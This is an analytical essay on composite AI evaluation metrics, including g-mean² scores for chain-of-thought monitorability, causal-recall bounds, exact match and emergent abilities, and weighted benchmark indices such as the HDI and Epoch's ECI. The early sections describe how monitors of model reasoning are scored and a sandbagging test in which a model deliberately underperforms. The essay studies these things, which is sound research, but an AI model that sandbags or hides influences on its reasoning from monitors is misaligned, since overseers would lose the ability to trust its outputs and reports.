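This makes middling values of g-mean² hard to interpret. Xiong and colleagues trained a small reasoning model on mathematics with three limits on response length. Its average g-mean² was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192, and they concluded that longer training responses can make reasoning harder to monitor. But a score of 0.36 could come from a monitor that catches 36% of cases with no false alarms, or from one that is right 60% of the time on both kinds of run. The fall to 0.29 could come from more missed cases or more false alarms.

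Readers can't reconstruct an average g-mean² exactly from average component rates alone, because the mean of the products equals the product of the means plus the covariance between the two rates. For example, if a monitor has rates of 0.9 and 0.6 on one task and 0.6 and 0.9 on another, its mean g-mean² is 0.54, but the product of its mean rates is 0.56.

### The intervention version

The simple version requires knowing which runs were bad, but researchers often know only that they changed the prompt and the model's answers shifted. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. Some prompts included a note that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. A monitor, GPT-5.4, read the models' reasoning with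 all the numbers removed and judged whether the note had influenced the estimate.

No one can tell whether the note changed a particular estimate, because some would have landed on the good side anyway. The intervention version of g-mean² therefore works with groups of runs. Let X = 1 if the prompt includes the note, Y = 1 if the estimate lands on the good side, and Z = 1 if the monitor flags the run. Then

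TPR bound = min{1, Pr(Y = 1, Z = 1 | X = 1) / [Pr(Y = 1 | X = 1) − Pr(Y = 1 | X = 0)]}

g-mean² = TPR bound × √(TNR with the note × TNR without it)

TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. The first TNR is computed on runs that had the note but landed on the bad side, and the second is computed on runs without the note.

Suppose 50 of 100 estimates are on the good side without the note and 80 of 100 are with it. The note accounts for at least 30 of those 80. If the monitor flags 24 of the 80, the TPR bound is 24/30, or 0.80, because the formula counts every flag as falling on a run that the note changed. With true negative rates of 0.98 and 0.99, g-mean² is 0.79.

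When Betley and colleagues broke their scores into these parts, both true negative rates were at or near 1 for every model, so differences in g-mean² between models came mostly from the TPR bound. The high true negative rates are probably a result of the design. A model that never saw a donation note has no reason to discuss one, so the monitor has little to flag, and the monitor was also instructed not to assume influence just because the reasoning mentioned the note. Including these rates in the score still guards against a monitor that flags everything.

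The TPR bound is itself a ratio, and its denominator depends on how strongly the note affects the model. Suppose the monitor always flags 30% of the good-side runs, and half of the estimates land on the good side without the note:

| Good-side runs with the note, out of 100 | Runs due to the note, at least | Flagged runs | TPR bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 18 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 |
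| 90 | 40 | 27 | 0.68 |

When the monitor flags the same share of runs, a model scores higher the less the note influences it. In Betley and colleagues' results, about 58% of GPT-5.6's estimates landed on the good side, so flagging 14% of those runs would be enough for a perfect bound. About 90% of Claude Opus 4.8's estimates did, so the monitor would have to flag 44% of them. These figures are pooled, whereas the published scores come from separate calculations for each question. But the strength of the note's influence can't explain the whole ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro was influenced about as strongly as Claude Opus 4.8, yet recent Gemini models were among the most monitorable and recent Claude models among the least.

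Betley and colleagues also estimate the number of influenced runs another way, by assuming that runs influenced by the note always land on the good side and the rest split evenly. In the example with 80 good-side runs, 60 runs would then be influenced and the other 40 would split 20–20, so the monitor's 24 flags would cover at most 40% of the influenced runs instead of 80%. The researchers find this model more plausible than assuming that the note affected only runs that would otherwise have landed on the bad side, but they follow Guan's team and use the smaller denominator for g-mean².

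### An upper limit on causal recall

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, worked out how the TPR bound relates to what researchers would like to know, which they call causal recall. This is the share of runs that the monitor flags among those whose outcome would not have occurred without the intervention. Let T be the share of target-outcome runs that the monitor flags when the intervention is present, and let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of the target outcome with and without the intervention. With R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, they proved that

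max{0, (T + R − 1)/R} ≤ causal recall ≤ min{1, T/R}

The right-hand side is the TPR bound, so the score used in g-mean² is an upper limit. This limit assumes that the monitor's flags fall on the runs that the intervention changed wherever possible, while the left-hand side assumes that they fall on the other runs wherever possible. In the example with 24 flags among 80 good-side runs, T is 0.3 and R is 0.375, so causal recall could be anywhere from 0 to 0.80. More data wouldn't close this gap, because it wouldn't show which runs the note changed. The two limits are guaranteed to meet only if the outcome never occurs without the intervention. According to Fu and colleagues, Guan's team published equivalent bounds in October 2026.

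Fu and colleagues then trained three open models to make their reasoning easier to monitor, using three training methods and three monitors. They left out the true negative rate measured without the intervention because it varied little, and calculated one score from the upper limit and one from the lower. Averaged over 12 tasks, the upper score rose in all 27 comparisons and the lower score in 26.

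On one of the tasks, the upper score for Qwen3.5-4B rose by 12.45 points on a 100-point scale after training, while the lower score fell by 6.22. A change in R, the share of target outcomes that the intervention accounts for, can cause this even if the monitor gets no better or worse at flagging target outcomes. For example, if the monitor flags 60% of target outcomes before and after training, but R falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the upper limit on recall rises from 0.75 to 1.00 and the lower limit falls from 0.50 to 0.33.

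A stricter check is whether the lower score after training exceeds the upper score before it. For Mistral Small 3.2, reinforcement learning moved the range from 36.55–45.76 to 61.60–76.28 when GPT-OSS-120B was the monitor. These ranges don't overlap, so apart from sampling error, the product of causal recall and the true negative rate must have increased. For Qwen3.5-9B, the same method and monitor gave 68.31–73.52 before training and 68.38–74.27 after it. Both scores rose, but the ranges overlap, so the true value could have risen or fallen.

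### A drop caused by noise

The denominator of the TPR bound is also a problem when an intervention has no effect. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that g-mean² is then undefined or uninformative, because there are no caused outcomes for the monitor to detect. Their original method excluded questions with a measured effect of zero or less. But when the true effect is zero, random variation makes about half of the estimates positive, so many uninformative questions remained.

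This produced a misleading trend in a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Late in a training run, g-mean² appeared to drop as the average effect of the intervention fell towards zero. Manual inspection suggested that many wrong answers at that stage were ordinary errors, which the monitor should not flag as sandbagging.

Requiring a large measured effect would remove many of these questions, but it would favour questions whose effects looked large by luck. Guan and colleagues therefore use 60% of each question's samples to decide whether its effect is large enough and the rest to calculate its score, so that the lucky results that get a question selected don't also enter its score. With this method, too few questions qualified from about step 600 onwards, and the results that had appeared to show a drop were too unreliable to report.

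A fall in g-mean² can also reflect a real change in the reasoning. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason more briefly and tested whether a monitor could still tell when a misleading cue had influenced a medical answer. With the strictest length target, g-mean² for Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Among responses that gave the answer suggested by the cue, the share that presented the cue as mere confirmation of a clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%. The composite alone couldn't show whether missed detections or false alarms caused the fall, but this increase makes missed detections a much more likely explanation.

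### A product meant to stop severe failures

A common argument for multiplying is that strength in one area should not make up for a dangerous failure in another. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) apply this argument in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*. They gave seven models clinical cases in a clean version and a harder one, with distractions such as irrelevant detail, emotional language or a patient who contradicts the test results. Their "metabolic index" measures how efficiently a model extracts the relevant facts:

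MI = recall × purity / log₁₀(tokens + 1)

Recall is the share of the relevant facts that the model found, and purity is the share of its stated facts that were correct. Their overall score multiplies three components:

KEM = (MI / highest MI observed) × (1 − flip rate) × fairness

The flip rate is the share of initially correct judgments that became wrong in the harder version. Fairness measures how little the extracted facts change with a patient's age, sex or background. Shen and colleagues call the product "non-compensatory" because a severe failure on any component pushes it towards zero.

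| Model | KEM | Mean MI | Fairness | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.831 | 5.06 | 0.900 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek | 0.805 | 4.79 | 0.900 | 0.055 |
| GPT-5 | 0.628 | 4.60 | 0.825 | 0.162 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.596 | 3.95 | 0.850 | 0.101 |
| Qwen-Int4 | 0.237 | 1.47 | 0.850 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.079 | 0.62 | 0.850 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3-8B-SFT | 0.039 | 0.49 | 0.675 | 0.397 |

KEM ranks these seven models in the same order as MI. MI varies tenfold across them, while one minus the flip rate varies by a factor of 1.6 and fairness by a factor of 1.3. The variances of their logs are about 0.89, 0.02 and 0.01. The flip rate and fairness components change only the distances between KEM scores.

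The log covariances are all positive, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9, so models that do well on one component tend to do well on the others. This counts against Shen and colleagues' conclusion that the three components impose "a genuine trade-off". They concluded this because no model came first on all three, which can easily happen without any trade-off.

The product also lets strong components offset weak ones more than its name suggests. A model with the highest MI and a fairness score of 0.9 could reverse half of its correct judgments and still score 0.45, well above the 0.30 line that Shen and colleagues draw between the frontier models and the rest. They also propose separate minimum standards: an MI above 2.0, a flip rate below 0.15 and fairness above 0.80. On the averages in the table, GPT-5 fails the flip-rate standard and Qwen3-Max passes all three. KEM still ranks GPT-5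 higher because its higher MI makes up for its flip rate, which is the kind of compensation the product was meant to prevent.

Averaging had already hidden part of that failure before any multiplication. GPT-5 reversed 27% of its correct judgments when patients contradicted the clinical evidence, but only 5% in a test of spotting the most urgent problem, and KEM uses the mean of the two.

The low KEM of Qwen-Int4, a compressed model, is a fair warning for someone who wants a complete summary of a patient's history, but a poor guide to how well the model judges contradictions and urgency. Qwen-Int4 seems to be the best example in favor of the product, because it had the lowest mean flip rate but extracted facts poorly. Shen and colleagues argue that its judgments were "absent, not stable", but their own counts suggest otherwise. Qwen-Int4 was right in 37 of the 40 harder contradiction cases,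 against 29 for GPT-5, and in 39 of the urgency cases, against 38.

MI is itself a composite, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that a model missed information. In the clean version of the cases with irrelevant detail, Qwen-Int4 had a recall of 0.931, and no model exceeded 0.950. But Qwen-Int4's MI was 2.67, while GPT-5's was about 5.1. Most of that gap must come from incorrect facts or longer answers.

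The MI values also don't fit the printed formula. The formula's highest possible score is 3.32, for a one-token answer with perfect recall and purity, but the table has values up to 5.06. A missing factor of ten would explain this, since a nearly perfect 100-token answer would then score a little under 5. Such a factor would cancel out of KEM, which divides by the highest MI. Because of that division, adding a model with twice Gemini's MI would halve every existing KEM score, and Qwen3-Max would fall below 0.30 even though its own MI hadn't changed.

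### What a zero does

If one factor is zero, the product is zero. A model with scores of 0, 0.95 and 0.95 ties with one that has 0, 0.10 and 0.10. This is reasonable if the zero makes both models unusable. It is a problem for developers tracking progress, because no improvement in the other two components will change the score.

A measured zero may also be due to chance. A monitor that catches none of 20 bad runs has a g-mean² of 0, but its underlying true positive rate could be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). If it had caught one of the 20, its score could have been as high as 0.05.

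The logarithm of zero is undefined, so some analysts replace zeros with a small number before calculating a geometric mean. The result can then depend mostly on the number they choose. If the two components are 0.9 and zero, replacing the zero with 0.01 gives a geometric mean of 0.095, and replacing it with 0.001 gives 0.030.

If a certain failure should rule a model out, a minimum standard for that component makes the rule explicit and lets readers see which standard a model failed. A product is better suited to cases where the components multiply, such as the chance of completing both of two independent steps.

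### Exact match as a long product

Exact match is a metric of that kind. It counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. If each token has the same probability p of being right, independently of the others, the probability of getting n tokens right is pⁿ:

| Success per token | Exact match, 10 tokens | Exact match, 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.0001 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
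| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

When a model's per-token accuracy improves steadily from 0.50 to 0.80, its exact-match score on ten-token answers rises only from about 0.001 to 0.11. Improving per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the score from 0.35 to 0.90. Because all ten factors rise together, the covariances between their logs are as large as the variances, and the log of the product has 100 times the variance of the log of a single factor.

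Real errors aren't independent, so the exact-match score depends on how they cluster. Suppose a model's average success rate is 0.90 per token on ten-token answers. It might get 90% of its answers entirely right and every token wrong in the rest, for an exact-match score of 0.90. Or it might make one error in every answer and score zero. The formula gives 0.35 in both cases.

This arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which smaller language models performed at about chance level and larger ones suddenly did much better. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the metric had created many of these jumps. Under a continuous metric, which gives partial credit, the same models' performance often improved smoothly with size.

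Others responded with evidence based on loss, which has no pass/fail threshold. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted performance against the loss that models reached in training. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even when measured with continuous metrics.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) describes another source of sudden jumps. Zhao and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results were bimodal, with some runs doing well, others doing badly, and few in between. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so their charts could show a jump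 or a smooth rise depending on the seeds.

The two groups remained when exact match was replaced with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token in the answer, averaged over the test examples. This rules out exact match's pass/fail threshold as the only cause of the grouping. However, the continuous metric still depends entirely on the worst token in each answer, much as exact match does.

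In a second experiment with a more ordinary loss, Zhao and colleagues reset the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 different ways and retrained each version on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the mixture was questions, one group of models scored near 0% because it hadn't learned to answer in the right format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The loss was also bimodal, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001).

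Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right. Exact match can turn steady progress into an apparent jump, but some jumps also appear in the loss. Averaging over seeds can hide the jumps that appear in the loss. If 30% of runs reach 90% accuracy and the rest score zero, the average is 27%, a score that no run achieved. As the share of successful runs grows with model size, the average rises smoothly, even though each run either learns the skill or doesn't.

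## Weighted indices and averages across benchmarks

Evaluators who combine many benchmarks usually average the scores instead of multiplying them. In an average, a gain on one benchmark offsets a loss on another at a fixed rate, which depends on choices that a leaderboard's readers rarely see. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) lists four stages in building an index: measurement, normalisation, weighting and aggregation.

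The choice of what to measure affects how much each skill counts, even in an equal average. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found that the 20 categories of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models use software tools, form only seven groups based on which models did well on which categories. One group contains six categories, while three groups contain a single category each. An equal average of all 20 categories would therefore give the largest group 30% of the weight and each of the smallest 5%, even if nobody intended that difference.

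### Normalising the components

Components often come in different units, such as percentages and ratings, so evaluators convert them to a common scale. Min-max normalisation gives the lowest-scoring model 0 and the highest-scoring model 1, which makes every model's result depend on the extremes. Here an evaluator averages two normalised benchmarks for models P, Q and R, and later adds model S:

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Index with three models | Index with four models |
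|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 22 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Q | 50 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| R | 40 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| S | 90 | 22 | – | 0.80 |

Q overtook P when S was added, although neither P's nor Q's scores had changed. S widened the range of scores on benchmark 1, so P's 10-point lead there counted for less in the composite score. Scaling scores between fixed limits, such as 0 and 100, avoids this problem.

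Another method standardises each benchmark's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so that every benchmark has the same spread. This can amplify noise. If all the models score between 96% and 98% on one test, much of the variation may be sampling error, but after standardising it counts as much as the variation on a test where scores run from 20% to 80%.

### Stated and effective weights

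Without standardising, the benchmark with the larger spread dominates. Suppose an index is the plain average of two unrelated benchmarks, A and B, with standard deviations of 20 points and 2 points across models. The index has a variance of (400 + 4)/4 = 101 and a standard deviation of 10.05. Its covariance with A is 400/2 = 200, and its covariance with B is 4/2 = 2, so the correlations are

r(index, A) = 200 / (10.05 × 20) = 0.995

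r(index, B) = 2 / (10.05 × 2) = 0.10

Both benchmarks have a stated weight of 50%, but A almost entirely determines the ranking. A component's influence on the ranking is its effective weight. To give A and B equal influence here, the evaluator would have to weight B ten times as heavily as A.

For any weighted average, the correlation between the index and component j is

r(index, xj) = (w1·S1·r1j + w2·S2·r2j + … + wk·Sk·rkj) / S

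where w is a stated weight, S1 to Sk are the components' standard deviations, r1j to rkj are their correlations with component j, and S is the standard deviation of the index. Because component j has a correlation of 1 with itself, it always contributes to this sum. If k components are unrelated and vary equally, the formula reduces to 1/√k. An average of four unrelated benchmarks therefore correlates at 0.5 with each of them, and an average of nine at 0.33. An evaluator who cited such a correlation as evidence that the index captures coding ability would only be reporting that coding is one of its parts.

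If every pair among k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the correlation between their average and each benchmark rises to √((1 + (k − 1)r)/k). For four benchmarks with r = 0.5, this is 0.79.

Redundant benchmarks also change the effective weights in an index. Suppose an evaluator standardises three benchmarks and averages them, but two produce identical standardised scores and the third is uncorrelated with them. The index correlates at 0.89 with the duplicated benchmark and at 0.45 with the third, just as if the evaluator had used only two benchmarks and given the duplicated one twice the weight.

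### Averaging ratios

Evaluators sometimes normalise by dividing each result by that of a reference system. Philip Fleming and John Wallace warned in 1986 that averaging such ratios can produce contradictory results. Take two computer systems and the time each needs for two tests:

| | System A | System B | A relative to B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 2.0 | 0.5 |
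| Test 2 | 50 seconds | 100 seconds | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | | | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | | | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose system A takes twice as long as system B on one benchmark and half as long on another. With B as the reference, A's relative times are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so A appears 25% slower. Switching the reference to A makes B appear 25% slower instead. This happens because a ratio of 2 raises the arithmetic mean more than a ratio of 0.5 lowers it, although both represent a twofold difference.

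The geometric mean removes the contradiction because the geometric mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means. The reference system's times cancel when two other systems are compared, so the choice of reference can't change their order.

The geometric mean can still be the wrong summary. System A finishes both tests in 70 seconds and system B takes 110, so someone who runs each test equally often should choose A, even though the two systems have the same geometric mean. The ranking also depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. Suppose one model has accuracies of 98% and 80% on two benchmarks, and another has 92% and 86%. Their arithmetic means are both 89%. The second model ranks higher on the geometric mean of accuracy (88.9% against 88.5%), but the first ranks higher on the geometric mean of the error rates (6.3% against 10.6%). A single zero also makes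 the geometric mean zero.

### Hidden rates of exchange

*Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011), an economics paper, contrasts two kinds of composite. Gross domestic product (GDP), an example of the first, adds up very different goods using market prices as weights, and economic theory explains when those prices are suitable. In the second, which Ravallion calls a "mashup index", neither theory nor established practice determines the components or their weights, so the producer is free to choose them. By this definition, most averages of AI benchmarks are mashup indices.

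Ravallion's main example was the United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, schooling and the logarithm of income. Any such index implies a rate of exchange, meaning how much of one component makes up for losing one unit of another. For the HDI, one such rate is the annual income per person that offsets a year of life expectancy. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion put this figure for 2010 at $0.51 in Zimbabwe and $8,800 in Qatar.

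The size of this range has two causes. Let y be income and L life expectancy, each with a lower and an upper limit for scaling. The value of one more year of life is the amount it adds to the index divided by the amount one more dollar adds. The HDI used an arithmetic mean until 2010, when it changed to a geometric mean:

arithmetic mean: y × ln(ymax/ymin) / (Lmax − Lmin)

geometric mean: y × ln(y/ymin) / (L − Lmin)

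With limits of $160 and $100,000 for income and 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, two invented countries get these values for an extra year of life:

| | Income $180, life expectancy 50 | Income $40,000, life expectancy 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $18 | $3,960 |
| Geometric mean | $0.71 | $3,680 |

Taking the logarithm of income makes a dollar count for more in a poor country, and this alone creates a 222-fold difference. The geometric mean widens the difference because the poor country's income is close to the lower limit. Its scaled income is therefore close to zero, and multiplying the other components by it means that improving them adds little to the index. Ravallion calculated that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of over 150 years to match the HDI of the Democratic Republic of Congo, which had the second-lowest score.

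He also objected that the weights were arbitrary. The HDI gave equal weights to health, education and income when it began in 1990, and 20 years of public debate had not changed them. He proposed instead a "dashboard" that reports the components separately and lets decision-makers weigh them for their own circumstances.

Ravallion also describes the reply from Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi, who helped produce the 2010 index. They argued that the HDI was never a complete measure of welfare and that no government would try to maximise it alone, so its rates of exchange don't measure how much anyone values a life. They attributed the low figures for poor countries to the index giving income less weight as income rises. Rodríguez also defended the geometric mean because it no longer lets a country fully make up for poor health with high income at a constant rate.

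Their explanation covers the logarithm but not the effect of the geometric mean. Ravallion also pointed out that they couldn't dismiss rates of exchange as irrelevant while praising the new formula for changing them. He seems right that users need to know these rates, whether or not the producer intended them as value judgments. The defenders have a stronger case when the index is only meant to start a discussion. With a dashboard, every reader has to do the weighing, and da Silva Vieira and colleagues note that a single number helps track and communicate progress. Even so, the UN's expert group on measuring progress beyond GDP chose a dashboard in its 2026 report.

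### Does reweighting change the leader?

Ravallion was also cautious about the common defence that an index's ranking would be nearly the same with other weights. The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business Index correlated at 0.982 with a version that used statistically estimated weights, but one country fell from about 50th to 80th. He observed that if all the components were perfectly correlated, the weights wouldn't matter, but there would be no point in combining them.

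Sha and Zhao tested weights on version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the AI company Hugging Face ran for open models. It averaged six benchmarks, and their data covered 4,576 models. Two of the benchmarks, BBH (reasoning puzzles) and MMLU-Pro (questions on academic subjects), had a rank correlation of 0.96. To measure redundancy across the whole set, Sha and Zhao split the variation between models into uncorrelated axes and calculated

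effective dimensionality = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of variance)

The statistic would be 6 if there were six equally important axes and 1 if there were only one, and for the leaderboard it was 1.7. Sha and Zhao call it a screening statistic, not a literal count of skills. It also depends on how spread out each benchmark's scores are, because they centred the scores but didn't standardise them for this calculation.

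They then drew 10,000 random sets of weights. When every possible set was equally likely, the leader changed in 38% of draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. But the weights in these draws were often lopsided, with the largest of the six averaging 41%, compared with 17% under equal weighting. The leader changed in 12% of draws when the weights stayed close to equal, typically within about five percentage points, and in 63% when the weights were extreme.

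The original leader ranked only 441st on the competition mathematics benchmark MATH. Removing MMLU-Pro moved it from first to fourth place overall, although the new ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.946 with the old one and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. The removal also moved 1,477 models by more than 100 places.

Sha and Zhao attribute this fragility to redundancy, an explanation that is only partly convincing. Redundant benchmarks give one skill extra weight, but they also make the index less sensitive to how that weight is divided among them. The leader can change only if the benchmarks disagree, and a change is more likely when the top scores are close, as they may well be among thousands of models.

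They also proved that for any positively weighted average of two benchmarks, the lower of its correlations with the two can't exceed √((1 + r)/2), where r is the correlation between the benchmarks. This is the equal-correlation formula above with k = 2. Among 188 mostly well-known models, MATH and a reasoning test called MuSR had a correlation of −0.64, so the limit was 0.42. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation was about +0.5, which raises the limit to 0.87. The same average can therefore summarise the two benchmarks well for one group of models and badly for another.

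### An index whose ranking survived

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 800 financial research tasks that required them to look up data with software tools. The overall score is the plain average of nine metrics, three calculated from formulas and six judged by a language model. The top three models stayed the same when Cao and colleagues dropped any one metric, gave the two groups of metrics equal weight, or used the median instead of the mean. The lowest Kendall correlation with the original ranking was 0.974, which means that only one of the 78 pairs of models changed places.

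The result is convincing for changes of this size, and it doesn't contradict Sha and Zhao's. Cao and colleagues made fairly mild changes to the weights, and their models' scores were widely spread, from 0.412 to 0.788. Most of the metrics also agree with each other. Their published results allow a calculation of how strongly the overall score correlates with its parts, each of which has a stated weight of 11.1%. These are four of the nine:

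| Metric | Range across models | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Logical progression (whether the steps follow a sensible order) | 1.32 to 4.51 out of 5 | 0.95 |
| Tool-calling F1 (whether the model uses the right tools) | 0.109 to 0.896 | 0.92 |
| Redundancy score (whether it avoids repeating identical calls) | 0.906 to 1.000 | 0.21 |
| Step efficiency (whether it needs no more steps than a reference solution) | 0.549 to 1.000 | −0.07 |

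Nine unrelated metrics with equal spread would each correlate at 0.33 with their average, so the two efficiency metrics have less influence than their stated weights suggest. They also give high scores to models that give up. Qwen-3.5-9B came last overall but had perfect scores on both, because it did so little that it had few chances to waste a step. Those two scores make up more than half of its total. Cao and colleagues recognise this behaviour and cite it as a reason to measure several things.

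The normalisation also inflates weak models' scores. Cao and colleagues describe it as converting the judge's ratings from a 1–5 scale to a 0–1 scale, but their worked example divides by 5, so the worst possible rating becomes 0.2. An agent that made one useless tool call and then stopped could score about 0.36 overall. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 would make the worst rating 0 and lower Qwen-3.5-9B's score from 0.41 to 0.29, but it would leave all 13 models in the same order.

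### The same ranking with different spacing

Analyses that use the distances between scores need more than a stable ranking. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses such distances to estimate how fast the price of AI fell for a given level of quality. It places 782 models on a single capability scale using 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks, ten of which serve as anchors that connect older models to newer ones. It then regresses the logarithm of each model's price per token on its capability and the month, so the month effects show how prices changed at constant capability.

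An audit found that six of the anchors worked differently for models released in different years. That could mean that newer models had seen the questions during training, although models from different years differ in other ways too. Zhu refitted the scale without those six. For the 496 models he could compare, the two scales had a rank correlation of 0.998, but the estimated price decline changed substantially. The table shows annual declines in log price from January 2025 to July 2026, under three ways of handling uncertainty about capability:

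| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten anchors | Without the six | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat each capability estimate as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Pull imprecise estimates towards typical values | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Draw plausible values at random | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

In the first row, the annual fall in price shrinks from about 59% to 32%. Zhu chose the method in the last row before the analysis, and with it the data don't establish a difference. He explains that this method tends to understate the link between price and capability, which would also reduce the effect of changing the scale.

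The quality-adjusted decline in the first row comes entirely from the rising capability of the models on sale, since their average price rose slightly. Capability rose by about 1.5 standard deviations on either scale. With all ten anchors, one standard deviation of capability went with a price about 2.7 times as high. Without the six, the price was only 1.6 times as high, so the same improvement accounts for a much smaller decline.

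Such a change doesn't affect rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores and not on the distances between them. The change doesn't matter for a leaderboard that only ranks models, but it does matter for a price index or a forecast of progress, because these use the distances.

### Safety behaviour and disclosure in one score

Combining different kinds of evidence can also change the size of a gap between groups. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) compiles public evidence on ten models, four closed and six open-weight. Its composite safety score averages six indicators. Four concern behaviour: resistance to a single attack, resistance to 100 attempts, avoidance of flattery, and privacy. The other two, transparency and auditability, concern what the developer discloses and whether outsiders can check it.

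| Average score | Closed models | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite safety | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Behaviour | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Disclosure | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

These averages come from the scores that Ulurmak and Kurban published for each model. Disclosure has a third of the weight but accounts for just over half of the gap between the two groups' composite scores, because the groups differ more on it. A reader who took the composite as a measure of behaviour would therefore overestimate how differently the two groups behave. The ten models still rank in the same order on behaviour alone as on the composite.

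The numbers are weak evidence about open and closed models because they come from different tests, and Ulurmak and Kurban estimated 13 of the 70 values in their main table. Their separate record of sources lists reported results on resistance to 100 attempts for only two of the ten models. Ulurmak and Kurban don't use the table to rank models or argue that either group is safer. Their case for reporting behaviour and disclosure separately doesn't depend on these numbers, since a developer can publish excellent documentation about a model that is easy to misuse.

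### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates weights from the data instead of setting them by hand. Its *Overview* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as a single scale of general capability built from 41 benchmarks. Models don't all have to be evaluated on the same benchmarks, because Epoch AI can estimate the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models evaluated on several of them.

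The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles item response theory, which education researchers use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. In a simple version,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a small gain in capability raises the expected score about five times as fast at 50% as at 95%. A nearly solved benchmark therefore gives little information about a strong model's capability, even if it has the same stated importance as any other. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds that the current index uses Bayesian modelling, which also estimates the uncertainty of the results.

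This approach assumes that the benchmarks all reflect one underlying ability. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues call such a model reflective, as opposed to a formative one, in which the components define what is measured. Swapping one benchmark for another should make little difference to a reflective index, but removing a component from a formative index changes what it measures. Ravallion raised the same issue about the Worldwide Governance Indicators, whose estimated weights are larger for sources that agree with each other. That makes sense if every source is a noisy measure of the same thing, but not if the sources measure different things.

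Describing an AI model by a single ability is a useful approximation with clear exceptions. Epoch AI warns that specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the method to four abilities, partly because a single scale of difficulty can't represent the fact that some tests are trivial for humans but hard for AI models.

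The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the gaps between models have meaning, as with ratings from head-to-head contests. Those gaps depend on the fitted statistical model and the selection of benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses them to measure how outdated the models tested in academic papers are. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The ranking alone is enough to show that most papers test weaker models, but the figure of 1.3 also depends on the spacing between scores. Zhu's results show that this spacing can change when the ranking barely does.

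### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

People chose the weights in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories, with 25% each for knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Because the weights are fixed by category, adding another coding test wouldn't increase coding's stated share. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories and 26.0 overall.

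Ten more points in any category add 2.5 points to the total, so raising Mistral Large 4's science score from 13 to 23 would count exactly as much as raising its knowledge work score from 40.6 to 50.6, even if the two gains took very different amounts of effort. The categories' effective weights are harder to see because they depend on how much models' scores vary in each category.

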